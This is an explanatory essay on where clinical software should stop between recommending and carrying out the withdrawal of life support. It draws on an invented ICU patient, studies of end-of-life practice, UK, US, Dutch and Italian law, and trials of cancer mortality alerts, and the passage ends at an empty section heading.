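# Where clinical AI must stop between recommending and enacting the withdrawal of life support

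## How life support is withdrawn and where software can enter

Intensive care units keep people alive while their organs fail, in the hope that the organs will recover. A ventilator breathes for the patient, drugs called vasopressors maintain blood pressure, and dialysis cleans the blood when the kidneys can't. These treatments are called life-sustaining because doctors would expect the patient to die soon without them. They often work, but they can also keep a patient alive long after recovery has become unlikely, and somebody then has to decide whether to continue them.

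Withdrawing means stopping a life-sustaining treatment that is already running, while withholding means not starting or not increasing one. Most people who die in intensive care die after one or the other. Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues (2025), in *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income*, analysed 10,547 deaths among intensive care patients in 36 countries. Of these deaths, 38.8% followed a withdrawal, 37.7% followed a decision to withhold, and 16.8% followed a failed resuscitation. The deaths occurred in 2015 and 2016, so the shares may have changed since.

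Some programs already estimate a patient's chance of dying, some advise doctors on what to do next, and some ventilators change their own settings. How much any of these systems should do when the question is whether to stop life support depends on which part of the work it takes over, and withdrawal has several parts.

### The steps of a withdrawal

Anna Weiss is an invented patient. She is 82, lives alone, has chronic lung disease and walks with a stick. She goes into hospital with pneumonia, and within a day she is sedated, on a ventilator and receiving a vasopressor. On the third day her kidneys fail and the team starts dialysis.

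The doctors first need a prognosis, which they base partly on examining her and partly on a severity score. A common one in the United States is APACHE IVa, a statistical model that uses first-day measurements, age, other illnesses and the admission diagnosis to estimate the probability of dying in hospital. If it gives Weiss 45%, that number describes a group of patients with measurements like hers, and patients within groups of the very old vary unusually widely. Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, warn that such models work poorly in this age group, and they trust repeated reassessment more than any single prediction.

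Experts also disagree about when to consider limiting treatment. Beil, van Heerden and colleagues (2023), in *Limiting life-sustaining treatment for very old ICU patients*, gave intensive care doctors from ten countries or regions the same case, an 87-year-old woman with failing lungs and heart who develops one complication after another. The doctors from Australia, England and Norway would consider limiting treatment when her kidneys failed, on day 2. The Polish doctor would consider it after her stroke, on day 6.

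Weiss's team uses a time-limited trial to deal with the uncertainty. *Admission to intensive care* describes this as an agreement between the team and the patient or family to treat for a fixed period, then continue if the patient has responded and stop if treatment is failing. Predictions get steadier as the days pass, and a family in shock gets time to take in what has happened. Nobody has settled how long a trial should run. The Brazilian doctor in the survey by Beil and colleagues usually proposes three to five days. Weiss's team and her daughter Clara agree on five days.

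Meanwhile the team tries to find out what Weiss would want. She can't tell them, and most patients in her position can't either. *Influence of age in end-of-life practices in worldwide ICUs (ETHICUS-2)* (Nagata, Sprung and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 12,200 patients. Between 75% and 80% of each age group lacked mental competence when doctors decided on limits to treatment, and only about one in ten had an advance directive, a statement of wishes made beforehand. So a surrogate, here Clara, speaks for the patient. If Clara knows her mother's wishes, she should apply them, which lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgement. If she doesn't, the standard is best interests, which means weighing the benefits and burdens of treatment for this patient, given whatever is known about her values.

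Surrogates wrongly predict the patient's treatment preferences in about a third of cases, according to a systematic review that Sviri and colleagues cite. Another review found that at least a third of surrogates suffer stress, guilt or doubt over the decision, often for months and sometimes for years. Patients' preferences also change. Over one year, more than a third of outpatients with serious heart, lung or kidney disease changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation. Clara remembers her mother saying, after visiting a neighbour in a nursing home, that she would rather be dead than live like that. This is real evidence of her mother's wishes, but it is the kind of remark people make in passing.

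By day five Weiss is no better, and the senior doctor makes a recommendation, as good practice requires. Sviri and colleagues reject the idea that doctors should list the options and leave the family to choose. The doctor tells Clara that more treatment is very unlikely to get her mother home, that survival would probably mean a nursing home and dependence on machines, and that the team advises stopping. Doctors once called such treatment futile. Many guidelines now keep that word for treatment that cannot achieve its physical purpose, and use "potentially inappropriate" for treatment that might work but that doctors see strong reasons against. Weiss's ventilator does achieve its physical purpose, so the doctor and Clara are discussing whether the result is worth having.

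The decision comes next, and who has the legal authority to make it depends on the country. Clara agrees and asks the team to wait a day for her brother.

The doctor writes the decision down as an order, and in many hospitals this is a structured form, or order set. Knapp, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Intensive End-of-Life Care*, introduced one in two units in Saskatchewan, Canada. Nurses using it score pain, agitation and breathlessness on standard scales, and doses of opioids and sedatives are linked to the scores. It also comes with a protocol for turning the ventilator down in steps. Marshall and Korzick (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU*, present American guidelines that also favour a protocol, with symptom checks before, during and after removal of the breathing tube. In the Canadian project, between 17% and 32% of charts, depending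 on the phase, lacked a completed order set, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. A program that looked only for the form would therefore miss some withdrawals.

Enacting the withdrawal covers entering that order, changing or stopping the device or drug, and giving the comfort medicines. *Intensive care clinicians’ experiences of palliative withdrawal of mechanical ventilation* compares two methods of withdrawing the ventilator. In terminal weaning, staff reduce the support gradually, and the patient often dies with the tube still in place. This causes less breathlessness and leaves time to adjust the drugs. In terminal extubation, staff stop the machine quickly and take the tube out. This avoids a drawn-out process but carries a higher risk of gasping and a blocked airway. Weiss's nurse gives morphine first, then a respiratory therapist lowers the support in steps. The team stops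 the vasopressor and doesn't restart dialysis.

From here care focuses on comfort, which means relieving pain, breathlessness and agitation and making room for the family. Care continues after life-sustaining treatment stops, and the wording matters to families. Stuart Finder, a Los Angeles ethicist interviewed for *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025), says that talk of "time to withdraw care" feeds their distrust. One member of the Canadian steering committee told Knapp and colleagues that nurses had felt they were causing death when they gave a sedative shortly before a patient died. A score on a chart gave them a reason for each dose. Total sedative doses and the time to death didn't change.

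Weiss dies forty minutes after the tube comes out. In the Canadian units, the median time to death was between 11 and 17 minutes, but times can vary widely. *Assisted ventilation withdrawal in motor neuron disease* reports a range of 10 minutes to over 54 hours among people with the disease who chose to stop ventilation, with no good way to predict who would live for hours. Those patients were mostly not in intensive care and their lungs failed for different reasons, so the range may not apply to intensive care patients.

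Some patients survive the withdrawal of life support. In a European study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over, summarised by Sviri and colleagues, 93.1% of those whose treatment doctors withdrew were dead within 30 days, leaving about 7% alive. Nearly half of those from whom doctors withheld treatment were alive. A withdrawal plan, and any software that carried it out, would therefore have to cover patients who survive.

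### How much practice varies

Where Weiss falls ill greatly affects how she dies. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021), the survey behind the figures on deaths above, covered patients who died or had some limit placed on their treatment. Doctors withdrew treatment from 52.8% of them in Northern Europe and 5.8% in Latin America. A country's wealth explains part of the difference. In the reanalysis by Martin-Loeches and colleagues, 42.6% of deaths in high-income countries followed withdrawal, compared with 10.8% in lower-middle-income countries, where seven in ten patients died after a failed resuscitation. The figures for lower-middle-income countries come from only 157 patients.

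Practice also varies within rich countries. In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) examined American admissions from 2014 and 2015 and counted any limit on treatment documented within the first 24 hours, from a do-not-resuscitate order to comfort measures only. Across 162 units, the rate ranged from 0 to 27.5%. The fifth of units with the highest rates recorded limits 3.58 times as often as the fifth with the lowest. After the researchers balanced the two groups on twelve patient characteristics, including age and severity of illness, the ratio was still 2.89. Local habit is the obvious candidate for explaining the remaining gap, though unmeasured differences between patients, such as frailty, may account for part of it.

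Research on brain injury has produced similar findings. Ayham Alkhachroum, a neurologist in Miami, and colleagues trained machine-learning models on data from 155,639 trauma patients to predict who would have treatment withdrawn. Kusterbeck reports that the hospital's withdrawal rate was among the top predictors, along with age and depth of coma.

This is a problem for any program that learns from hospital records, because the deaths in those records partly result from earlier treatment decisions. APACHE IVa has no term for a decision to limit treatment. For the patients in Nyambod and colleagues' study who received comfort measures only, the model predicted that 39.6% would die in hospital, and 74.1% did. Their doctors may have seen something that the score missed, but stopping treatment must also have caused some of the gap, and the data can't separate the two. If a pessimistic prediction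 leads a team to stop treatment, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. A model trained on such self-fulfilling prophecies will predict a higher risk of death for similar patients.

### Five levels of software involvement

Software could enter Weiss's case at almost any step. It helps to sort the possibilities by how far along the sequence the program reaches.

1. It predicts. APACHE IVa puts a number on her chance of dying in hospital and leaves the use of that number to the reader.
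2. It prompts a conversation. An alert might message her doctor when the predicted risk passes a threshold, suggesting a talk with Clara about the goals of treatment. The program has now influenced when the question comes up.
3. It recommends. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built a system on the choices that 36 Dutch intensive care doctors made in hypothetical cases. A doctor enters the patient's details and sees what percentage of colleagues would continue, try for another week or withdraw. Strictly this is a forecast of opinion. But its output is a set of treatment choices with weights on them, and a doctor who sees a large majority for one of them will probably read it as advice.
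4. It prepares or enters the order. A program could read the notes of the family meeting and fill in the withdrawal form, doses included, for the doctor to sign.
5. It changes the treatment. A closed-loop ventilator measures the patient's breathing and adjusts its own settings to hold a target.

The levels describe the software's reach, and a higher level is not always more dangerous. A ventilator that lowers the oxygen by a few per cent is on level five and may be harmless, while a number on level one can lead to a patient's death if everyone treats it as the decision.

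### From recommending to enacting

Still, the step from level three to level four or five most needs safeguards. If a program wrongly recommends stopping Weiss's ventilator, her doctor can ignore it or Clara can ask for two more days, and then the error does no harm. Once the tube is out, there is about a quarter of an hour to notice a mistake, judging by the Canadian medians, and the sedation she needs for comfort makes signs of recovery harder to see.

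Someone also has to answer for the decision. Clara may want to know, that evening or a year later, why her mother's treatment stopped. A doctor who made the recommendation can explain it, defend it to a colleague or a court, and admit to having been wrong, but nobody can do this if a program made the choice and the doctor merely let it proceed.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle the choice, because two women with the same 45% risk and the same prospect of a nursing home could reasonably want opposite things. Alkhachroum says the team's own models "predict what is likely to happen, not what ought to happen", and opposes using them to decide individual cases.

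A signature is the usual way to separate recommending withdrawal from enacting it, but it can mean very little. Software can also begin to function at a higher level without any change to its code. For example, the creators of the ICH score, which measures the severity of bleeding in the brain, have explicitly discouraged using it to guide prognosis at the bedside. Nina Massad, also a neurologist in Miami, told Kusterbeck that doctors do so anyway. In a study of 12,426 stroke patients, she and her colleagues found that higher scores were strongly associated with withdrawal, including early withdrawal. Sicker patients have higher scores and would lose treatment more often in any case, so the correlation alone doesn't show that using the score leads to withdrawal, though it is consistent with what Massad sees on the ward.

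May Hua, an anaesthesiologist at Columbia University, doubts that a machine's assessment would sway families. Scores already put some patients' risk of death at 80% or 90%, Hua says, and this doesn't really change whether the family wants to stop. That seems plausible for Clara, but a score may still sway her doctor, who reads it before meeting her, chooses how to word the prognosis, and may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

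A prepared order narrows the gap further, because signing a completed form takes a second, whereas refusing means reopening the chart, working out what the program got wrong and perhaps explaining the delay to staff who need the bed. The doctor who signs has formally made the decision, but the signature doesn't record whether they reviewed it, for example by examining Weiss that morning and speaking to Clara.

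## Who may decide to stop treatment

Several judgements precede a doctor's signature on a withdrawal order, and medical ethics and law assigned most of them to particular people long before software could attempt them. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, sets its standards in *Treatment and care towards the end of life*, which took effect in 2010 and has since been updated. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body with no legal power to regulate doctors, addresses the same subject in *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, an opinion in its ethics code.

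The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), an intensive care society based in the US, published the guideline that Marshall and Korzick present in December 2025. It makes nine suggestions. The evidence is of moderate certainty for two of them, which are structured tools for shared decisions, such as meeting plans and decision aids, and protocols for withdrawal. It is of low certainty for six and very low for one. The guideline also includes three statements of good practice and one item on which the panel found too little evidence to make a recommendation. One doctor who rated the guideline for a McMaster University service said that most of the recommendations have little data behind them. That is a fair complaint about, for example, the effect of ethics consultations, but it doesn't mean that anyone doubts whether the patient's surrogate should have a say.

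### The seven judgements

| Judgement | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have capacity? | Treating doctor | Treating doctor |
| Is treatment futile? | Senior doctor, with a second opinion if in serious dispute | Treating doctor, with an ethics committee if in dispute |
| What would the patient want? | Patient's own statements, then family and friends | Patient's own statements, then the surrogate |
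| Should treatment stop? | Legally appointed proxy if there is one, otherwise the doctor | Surrogate |
| Who settles a disagreement? | Second opinion or mediation, then a court | Ethics committee; courts vary by state |
| Who orders the withdrawal? | Doctor | Doctor |
| Who treats the symptoms? | Doctors and nurses | Doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists |

Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. Doctors must presume that an adult has it, and the GMC forbids them to conclude that a patient lacks it merely because of age, illness or an apparent inability to communicate. They must also assess it separately for each decision and help the patient take part. Anna Weiss, the invented patient on a ventilator, lacks capacity while she is sedated, but her team might be able to lighten the sedation for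 an hour and ask her yes-or-no questions. A program that went straight to her daughter Clara because the chart listed Weiss as sedated would skip this attempt to involve her.

Even deciding that treatment is futile, which looks more technical, involves "necessary value judgments", according to an earlier AMA opinion reprinted in *AMA's ethics guideline on medical futility policies* (2003). These include the patient's or proxy's view of which outcomes are worthwhile. If a treatment's benefit is in reasonable doubt, the GMC's guidance is to start it and explain at the outset on what basis the team will later continue or stop. If there is a serious difference of opinion, the doctor must seek advice or a second opinion. Under the GMC's guidance, a second opinion should come from a senior clinician who has examined the patient but isn't directly involved in their care. Software that reads only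 the records can't supply one, however accurate it is.

American guidance relies mainly on the surrogate to determine what the patient would want. *AMA Code Says* (2018), a summary of the code in the AMA's ethics journal, states that surrogates should use substituted judgement, deciding as the patient would have, and rely on the patient's best interests when they can't. If a surrogate's wishes contradict an advance directive, the doctor should turn to an ethics committee.

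In the United States, Clara decides whether to stop her mother's treatment. In the UK, unless her mother has given her legal power over such decisions, she advises the team about her mother's wishes and values, and the doctor must not give her the impression that she is making the decision. The conversation described earlier, in which the doctor recommends stopping and Clara agrees, could sound much the same in both countries but have a different legal meaning. If a program's forecast frightens Clara into agreeing, in the United States it has swayed the person making the decision, while in the UK it has swayed someone the team consults about what her mother would want.

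When a patient has nobody to speak for them, hospitals in England and Wales must arrange an independent advocate for decisions about serious treatment. The advocate can make enquiries and represent the patient's interests but can't make the decision. The AMA sends such cases to an ethics committee, as it does when the surrogate and the team can't agree, or when the doctor believes the surrogate is clearly violating what the patient wanted or acting against the patient's medical interest.

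Neither code gives much detail about the order as a separate act, but the GMC requires a record of the decision and of whom the doctor consulted. A program could fill in that record, but the doctor would still have to have consulted those people. Symptom treatment continues after the order. The GMC wants doctors to explain to families that they will keep monitoring the patient and will review the decision if the patient's condition changes, so somebody has to stay near enough to notice a change.

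The AMA sees no ethical difference between withholding treatment and withdrawing it, although it grants that they can feel different. Some laws do distinguish between them. Israel, for example, restricts switching off a ventilator that is already running. A later section discusses the timers proposed there in response.

### A dispute in England

Suppose Clara had disagreed on day five and told the team to continue treatment. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 would require a decision in the patient's best interests. Whoever decides must consider the patient's past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the views of people close to her, and must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death.

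In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court's first case under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, Lady Hale distinguished the best interests test from substituted judgement. The patient's preferences are an important part of best interests, but they don't automatically prevail. She also explained that the court asks whether giving the treatment is in the patient's best interests, rather than whether withdrawing it is, because a doctor needs a justification for giving invasive treatment to someone who can't consent. If the treatment isn't in the patient's best interests, giving it is unlawful, so keeping a ventilator running also needs a justification.

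David James was a professional musician in his late sixties who had spent months on a ventilator. His doctors unanimously thought that if he got worse he shouldn't receive vasopressors, a form of dialysis or resuscitation. His family disagreed. He seemed to recognise them, kissed his wife when she leaned in, and appeared to enjoy videos on his son's phone. The first judge refused to declare it lawful to withhold these treatments. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, reasoning that treatment is futile unless it has a real prospect of curing or easing the life-threatening illness.

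The Supreme Court rejected that definition. It held that treatment is futile if it is ineffective or of no benefit to the patient, and that "recovery" means regaining a quality of life that the patient would regard as worthwhile, even if it falls far short of good health. The court still agreed with the Court of Appeal's result, because James had deteriorated sharply in the two weeks between the hearings. He died ten days after the second hearing.

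A mortality score can't establish futility on this definition, except perhaps when the predicted risk is close to 100%. The score doesn't measure what James would have considered worthwhile. His condition also fluctuated, so the score would have needed recalculating within days. Lady Hale praised the first judge's caution about making declarations in advance for such a patient.

Most cases never reach a judge. In *An NHS Trust and others v Y* (2018), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who never regained consciousness after a cardiac arrest, and whose family and doctors all thought that tube feeding should stop. The court held that they didn't need a court's permission to stop it. But if the choice is finely balanced, or if doctors or relatives disagree, it said an application to court "can and should be made".

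English courts are now arguing about how far that duty reaches. Mr Barnor had a series of strokes from April 2025 that left him with irreversible brain damage, and he came to depend on dialysis. His dialysis line failed in January 2026, and his doctors decided not to insert another long-term one. According to the case summary for *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust*, the hospital called this a clinical decision and told the family's solicitor that Mr Barnor would probably die within days. His daughter applied to the Court of Protection, which handles such cases. The judge refused to let the case start because the doctors were no longer offering dialysis, which left the court no option to consider.

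The Court of Appeal's *Lesley Barnor Townsend -v- Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026) overturned that refusal, though Barnor died on the morning of his best interests hearing. Lord Justice Baker wrote that every such decision, even a clinical one, must be a best interests decision, and that a hospital can't pre-empt the court by stopping treatment on its own authority. But he accepted that a court can't compel doctors to give treatment they consider inappropriate, and he expected judges to side with the doctors in many, perhaps most, of these cases.

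*Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?*, a post on the legal blog Mental Capacity Law and Policy, argues that the ruling fits badly with earlier Supreme Court authority. According to the post, patients with capacity can refuse treatment but can't demand it, so the best interests test shouldn't entitle patients without capacity to more. This objection seems serious. The Supreme Court will hear the hospital's appeal in January 2027, so the present rule may not last.

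An application doesn't always end in withdrawal. In November 2026 the same blog, in *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom*, reported the case of RFA, a 60-year-old woman who had been severely brain-damaged for five years. The judge doubted how much anyone could learn from a family's memories of a "fighter", because hardly anyone imagines such a condition in advance. He relied more on observations that RFA followed her husband and daughter with her eyes across a room, seemed free of pain, and responded to the music of Robbie Williams. Much of this evidence came from people who had watched her with her family. He concluded "by a fine margin" that tube feeding should continue.

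### Texas, the Netherlands and Italy

In Texas, Clara's refusal would start a procedure under the state's Advance Directives Act. When a doctor won't follow a treatment decision made for a patient who can't communicate or lacks competence, an ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal. The procedure also applies when a doctor refuses to stop treatment, and section 166.052 of the Texas Health and Safety Code provides a notice for families in that situation. Legislators amended the Act in 2023 with *H.B. No. 3162*, which took effect that September. According to the Texas Hospital Association's summary, the family now gets seven days' notice of the committee meeting instead of 48 hours. The treating doctor can't sit on the committee, and life-sustaining treatment continues during the review.

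If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must look for another hospital that will accept the patient, and treatment continues for 25 days, up from 10 before 2023. According to the Texas Legislature's official analysis, doctors must also perform certain procedures that a transfer requires. After the 25 days, the doctor may stop treatment. Clara could ask a judge for more time, but the judge could grant it only after concluding that there was a reasonable expectation of finding a willing hospital. The judge would not decide whether stopping treatment was right for her mother. Doctors who follow the procedure are immune from lawsuits and professional discipline.

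Under *C.S.H.B. No. 3162* (2023), the committee must consider the patient's well-being but "may not make any judgment on the patient's quality of life". English judges give considerable weight to quality of life as the patient would see it. A forecast that Weiss would survive but need permanent nursing care would be important evidence for an English judge, but a Texas committee probably couldn't treat it as a reason to stop treatment. A program that weighed such outcomes when recommending withdrawal would be using a consideration that England requires and Texas forbids, and its users might not know it was doing so.

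Texas collects some evidence about its procedure by requiring hospitals to report each case to the state, including how long the patient had been in the hospital and whether the committee met (*Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes*).

Dutch law leaves more of the decision to the doctor. The statute on medical treatment contracts requires doctors to act as good care providers under their profession's standards, and Dutch medicine and courts don't consider futile treatment part of that duty. If Weiss's doctor judged further ventilation medically futile, the team could stop without Clara's consent, though it would have to inform her and would normally try to persuade her. Weiss's death would count as natural, and the rules for reporting euthanasia wouldn't apply. Clara could refuse treatment on her mother's behalf, but she couldn't insist on treatment the doctor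 considered futile. She could seek an urgent court ruling beforehand or complain to a disciplinary tribunal afterwards.

The Dutch standard is a professional one, so what colleagues would do is relevant to whether a doctor acted properly. This gives unusual weight to the Dutch system, mentioned earlier, that shows doctors how many colleagues would withdraw treatment. A large majority could start to look like proof that withdrawal meets the standard, even though those colleagues never saw the patient.

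Under Italy's Law 219/2017, a competent patient may refuse or stop any treatment, including ventilation and tube feeding, and a doctor who respects the refusal bears no civil or criminal liability for it. People can also write advance directives and name a fiduciary (*fiduciario*) to speak for them. A doctor may depart from a directive, with the fiduciary's agreement, if it is plainly incongruous, if it doesn't match the patient's current condition, or if new treatments offer a real chance of improvement. If the doctor and fiduciary disagree, a guardianship judge decides.

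Weiss left no written instructions and named nobody to decide for her, so in Italy Clara wouldn't have the authority to decide just because she is Weiss's daughter. A court could give her that authority. Otherwise the doctors would decide. The law forbids them "unreasonable obstinacy" in treating a patient who has a poor short-term prognosis or is about to die. It also counts time spent communicating with the patient as time spent on care.

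### A conclusion, a conversation or a person

These rules protect different things. The Dutch rule on futility mostly leaves it to a doctor to judge that treatment no longer makes medical sense. Much of the Italian law protects a conversation between doctor and patient, or what the patient wrote down while still able to have one. Texas guarantees a hearing and a period of time, then gives the doctor immunity, so the family has little recourse against anyone once the hospital has followed the steps.

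In the Barnor case in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Baker expected judges to agree with the doctors most of the time, perhaps quickly, but still insisted that "the decision is for the Court, not the clinicians". This position is the hardest to explain if only the conclusion matters. Baker was protecting the family's access to somebody independent who must hear them and give reasons. It is fair to ask whether this protection justifies the very substantial medical and legal resources that he acknowledged such cases consume.

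The conclusion is the only one of these protected things that software might one day supply as well as a doctor does. A program can prepare Clara for a conversation, but the law requires a doctor to hold it, and a tribunal can't strike a program off a register.

The professional documents leave this mostly implicit. None of the 13 items in the SCCM's December 2025 guideline mentions AI, and neither does the AMA's opinion. An Italian medical society has taken a position on programs that predict patients' wishes, which a later section describes. Otherwise, the clearest statements come from intensive care doctors writing on their own behalf. In *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit*, Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues (2026) hold that the treating team remains responsible when an algorithm's recommendation conflicts with the bedside assessment. They worry that doctors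 will give an objective-looking number too much weight when time is short.

Tan, Modra and Hensman, three Australian doctors, say in *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* (2025) that doctors should interpret every AI output in light of the patient's values. They add that a doctor must be able to question how a recommendation was reached, which deep learning often makes difficult. They also say that intensive care training in Australia doesn't explicitly cover AI. If they are right about the training, many doctors are responsible for outputs they have never learned to assess.

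### Must a moral agent decide?

Most of these statements rest on the argument, raised earlier, that somebody has to answer for the decision. A stricter form of the argument requires that this person acted for reasons and can be blamed or punished if the reasons were bad. Philosophers call someone who meets these conditions a moral agent. Current software can print reasons, but nobody can sensibly punish it, so on this view a program may inform the decision but not make it. In the 2010 edition of *Treatment and care towards the end of life*, the GMC states the professional version of the argument, telling doctors that they are "personally accountable" and must always be prepared to justify their decisions.

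The obvious objection to requiring a moral agent to make the decision is that people don't make it very well. Hospitals differ greatly in how they treat similar patients, and surrogates often misjudge what the patient wants. In a survey of American intensive care doctors summarised by NEJM Clinician, 93% thought it appropriate to recommend a course of action to surrogates, but what they reported doing varied widely. If a patient's treatment depends this much on the hospital, it is hard to see what the family gains from knowing that a moral agent was responsible.

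Some of this variation, though nobody knows how much, is harmless or even desirable, because patients' wishes and cultures differ. The rest is a fault in how people make these decisions. That doesn't mean software should take them over, since a model trained on those decisions could learn the same local habits and repeat them in every hospital that bought it. The variation is a much better argument for giving doctors and families better evidence and checking their reasoning more often.

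In the James case, an independent specialist first reported that even James's current treatment was inappropriate because he would never function as a musician again. That is a poor reason to let someone die when he still enjoys seeing his family. The specialist later withdrew that reason, and the judge gave his revised assessment no additional weight. The error came to light because the specialist had to write down his reasons for a court. Very few decisions to withdraw treatment reach a court, and similar reasoning in an ordinary family meeting would probably go unnoticed. Accountability therefore improves decisions only when someone reviews the reasons, and its defenders tend to assume more review than happens.

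Another reply is that a company or hospital could answer for the program, as a manufacturer answers for a faulty infusion pump. Clara might then get compensation, but nobody who had considered her mother's case would explain to her why treatment stopped. This kind of liability also works best for faults that an engineer can identify, and a recommendation to withdraw treatment may be wrong only because the program misjudged what Weiss cared about. A later section covers the added requirements of device and data protection law.

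The argument for requiring a human decision is weakest if a program proves much better than relatives and doctors at telling what patients want. Some people would then live on, or die, against their wishes because a person overruled the program's better guess. Treating the program's estimate as evidence, and expecting the decision-maker to explain any departure from it, would avoid much of that harm. The remaining harm would depend on how often people overruled the program and were wrong.

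## Mortality alerts that prompt conversations about dying

Many of the alerts that prompt doctors to talk with patients about their goals run in cancer clinics, where most patients can still speak for themselves. Such a talk, months earlier, might have spared Clara much of her guesswork about her mother's wishes. Most people with cancer die without any record of one. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which cancer doctors correctly identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within 6 to 12 months.

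### From the record to the text message

The University of Pennsylvania's health system (Penn) ran one of the first randomised trials of such an alert. Its algorithm uses data the clinic already holds. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) describes 559 variables, including age, counts of diagnosis codes and blood tests from the previous six months. A low level of albumin, a blood protein, was among the strongest signs of risk. The model learned from past patients which combinations of variables tended to precede death, and it estimates each new patient's probability of dying within 180 days.

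In the trial, the algorithm ran every Thursday morning on all patients with an appointment the following week. Each clinician then received an email linking to a list of patients suggested for a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about how patients understand their illness and what matters to them. The list included up to six patients with the highest risk of death and left out anyone below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, the system texted the clinician a reminder, unless the clinician had ticked a box to decline it or someone had held the conversation in the past two months. The weekly email also showed clinicians how many conversations they had held compared with their colleagues.

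### Choosing the threshold

The choice of risk threshold for putting a patient on the list depends partly on how many conversations the staff can manage. In the 2019 study, Parikh and colleagues set the workload at 2% of visits, then found the predicted risk that would produce it. For the same patients, the threshold was 15% with one type of model and 33% with another.

The trial's 10% threshold was low. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed 20,506 patients. The algorithm flagged 2,261 of them, and 795 of those died during the study. Among the 18,245 it didn't flag, 622 died. The algorithm had therefore flagged 56% of the patients who died, and about two in three flagged patients were still alive at the end.

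A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the patients who die. Physician's Weekly reports a test of the Penn algorithm at a 40% threshold, which flagged 2.5% of patients. Of those, 45.2% died within 180 days, compared with 3.1% of the rest. At those rates, a clinic with 10,000 patients would flag 250, of whom 113 would die within 180 days. Another 302 patients would die in that time without being flagged.

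| Threshold | Deaths the alert caught | Deaths it missed | Flagged patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 44 | 103 |
| 40% | 27 | 73 | 33 |

The rows come from different patients and different follow-up periods, so the comparison is rough. On these numbers, lowering the threshold finds 29 more dying patients but raises 70 more false alarms. That seems acceptable when a flag leads only to a conversation, since a person with a 15% chance of dying within six months probably loses little by having it early. It would be indefensible if the flag counted as a reason to stop treatment. A threshold is justified only for the action attached to it, so a hospital that wants to use the same flag for something else, such as deciding who gets an intensive care bed, has to justify the threshold again.

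Hospitals that buy an alert also get a threshold that someone else chose. Epic, an American company that makes medical record software, sells an End of Life Care Index that estimates the risk of dying within a year. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) tested the index on 1,283 Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer. The index flagged 484 patients, of whom 186 died within the year, and missed another 111 who died. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the index had given the higher score to the patient who died in 73% of cases. That figure was 70% among the oldest third of patients, and Epic had reported 86% for cancer patients. The researchers had a stake in the result, because they were comparing Epic's index with Stanford's own model, which did better. But Epic itself warns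 in its documentation that the index doesn't account for cancer stage, which is a large omission in an oncology clinic.

### The Penn trials

The 2020 trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine clinics. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts without the alert and groups of clinics switch it on in random order, a few weeks apart. Conversations took place at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients before the alert was switched on and 15.2% after. All the clinicians had already been trained in these conversations, and for about a year they had received weekly emails comparing them with their peers. The list and the text messages therefore probably caused most of the increase.

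The increase mostly lasted. After 40 weeks, Manz and colleagues found that clinicians had these conversations at 13.5% of high-risk visits, compared with 3.4% without the alert. The rate also rose among patients the algorithm hadn't flagged, from 0.9% to 3.0%, perhaps because the messages prompted clinicians to think about prognosis in general.

The effect on treatment is less certain. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Enrolment in hospice, which provides comfort-focused care for people close to death, didn't change, nor did intensive care admissions or deaths in hospital. The raw difference in late cancer treatment is small and the control figure comes from only 24 patients, yet after statistical adjustment the odds of receiving such treatment fell by three quarters. Among patients the algorithm had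 flagged, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The alert probably produced more conversations, but it is unclear whether it changed how people died.

Ravi Parikh, who helped run the trial, said in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that a small number of enthusiastic doctors drove most of the increase in conversations, and that others doubted some of the flags. In the 2019 study, clinicians thought a conversation was appropriate for only 59% of the flagged patients they assessed. Those patients had almost the same predicted risk as the rest, so the clinicians were evidently basing their decisions on something else.

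Penn then tested whether adding to the text messages would prompt more conversations. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, randomised 4,450 high-risk patients and their clinicians to the texts alone or to the texts plus peer comparisons for clinicians, a short questionnaire for patients, or both. Within six months, 11.2% of patients in the texts-only group had a documented conversation, compared with 11.5% with either addition alone and 14.1% with both. *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (2024) reports that documented planning talks rose substantially on a cancer ward at Duke, but hospice referrals, resuscitation status, intensive care use and deaths did not change.

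### When the referral goes ahead by default

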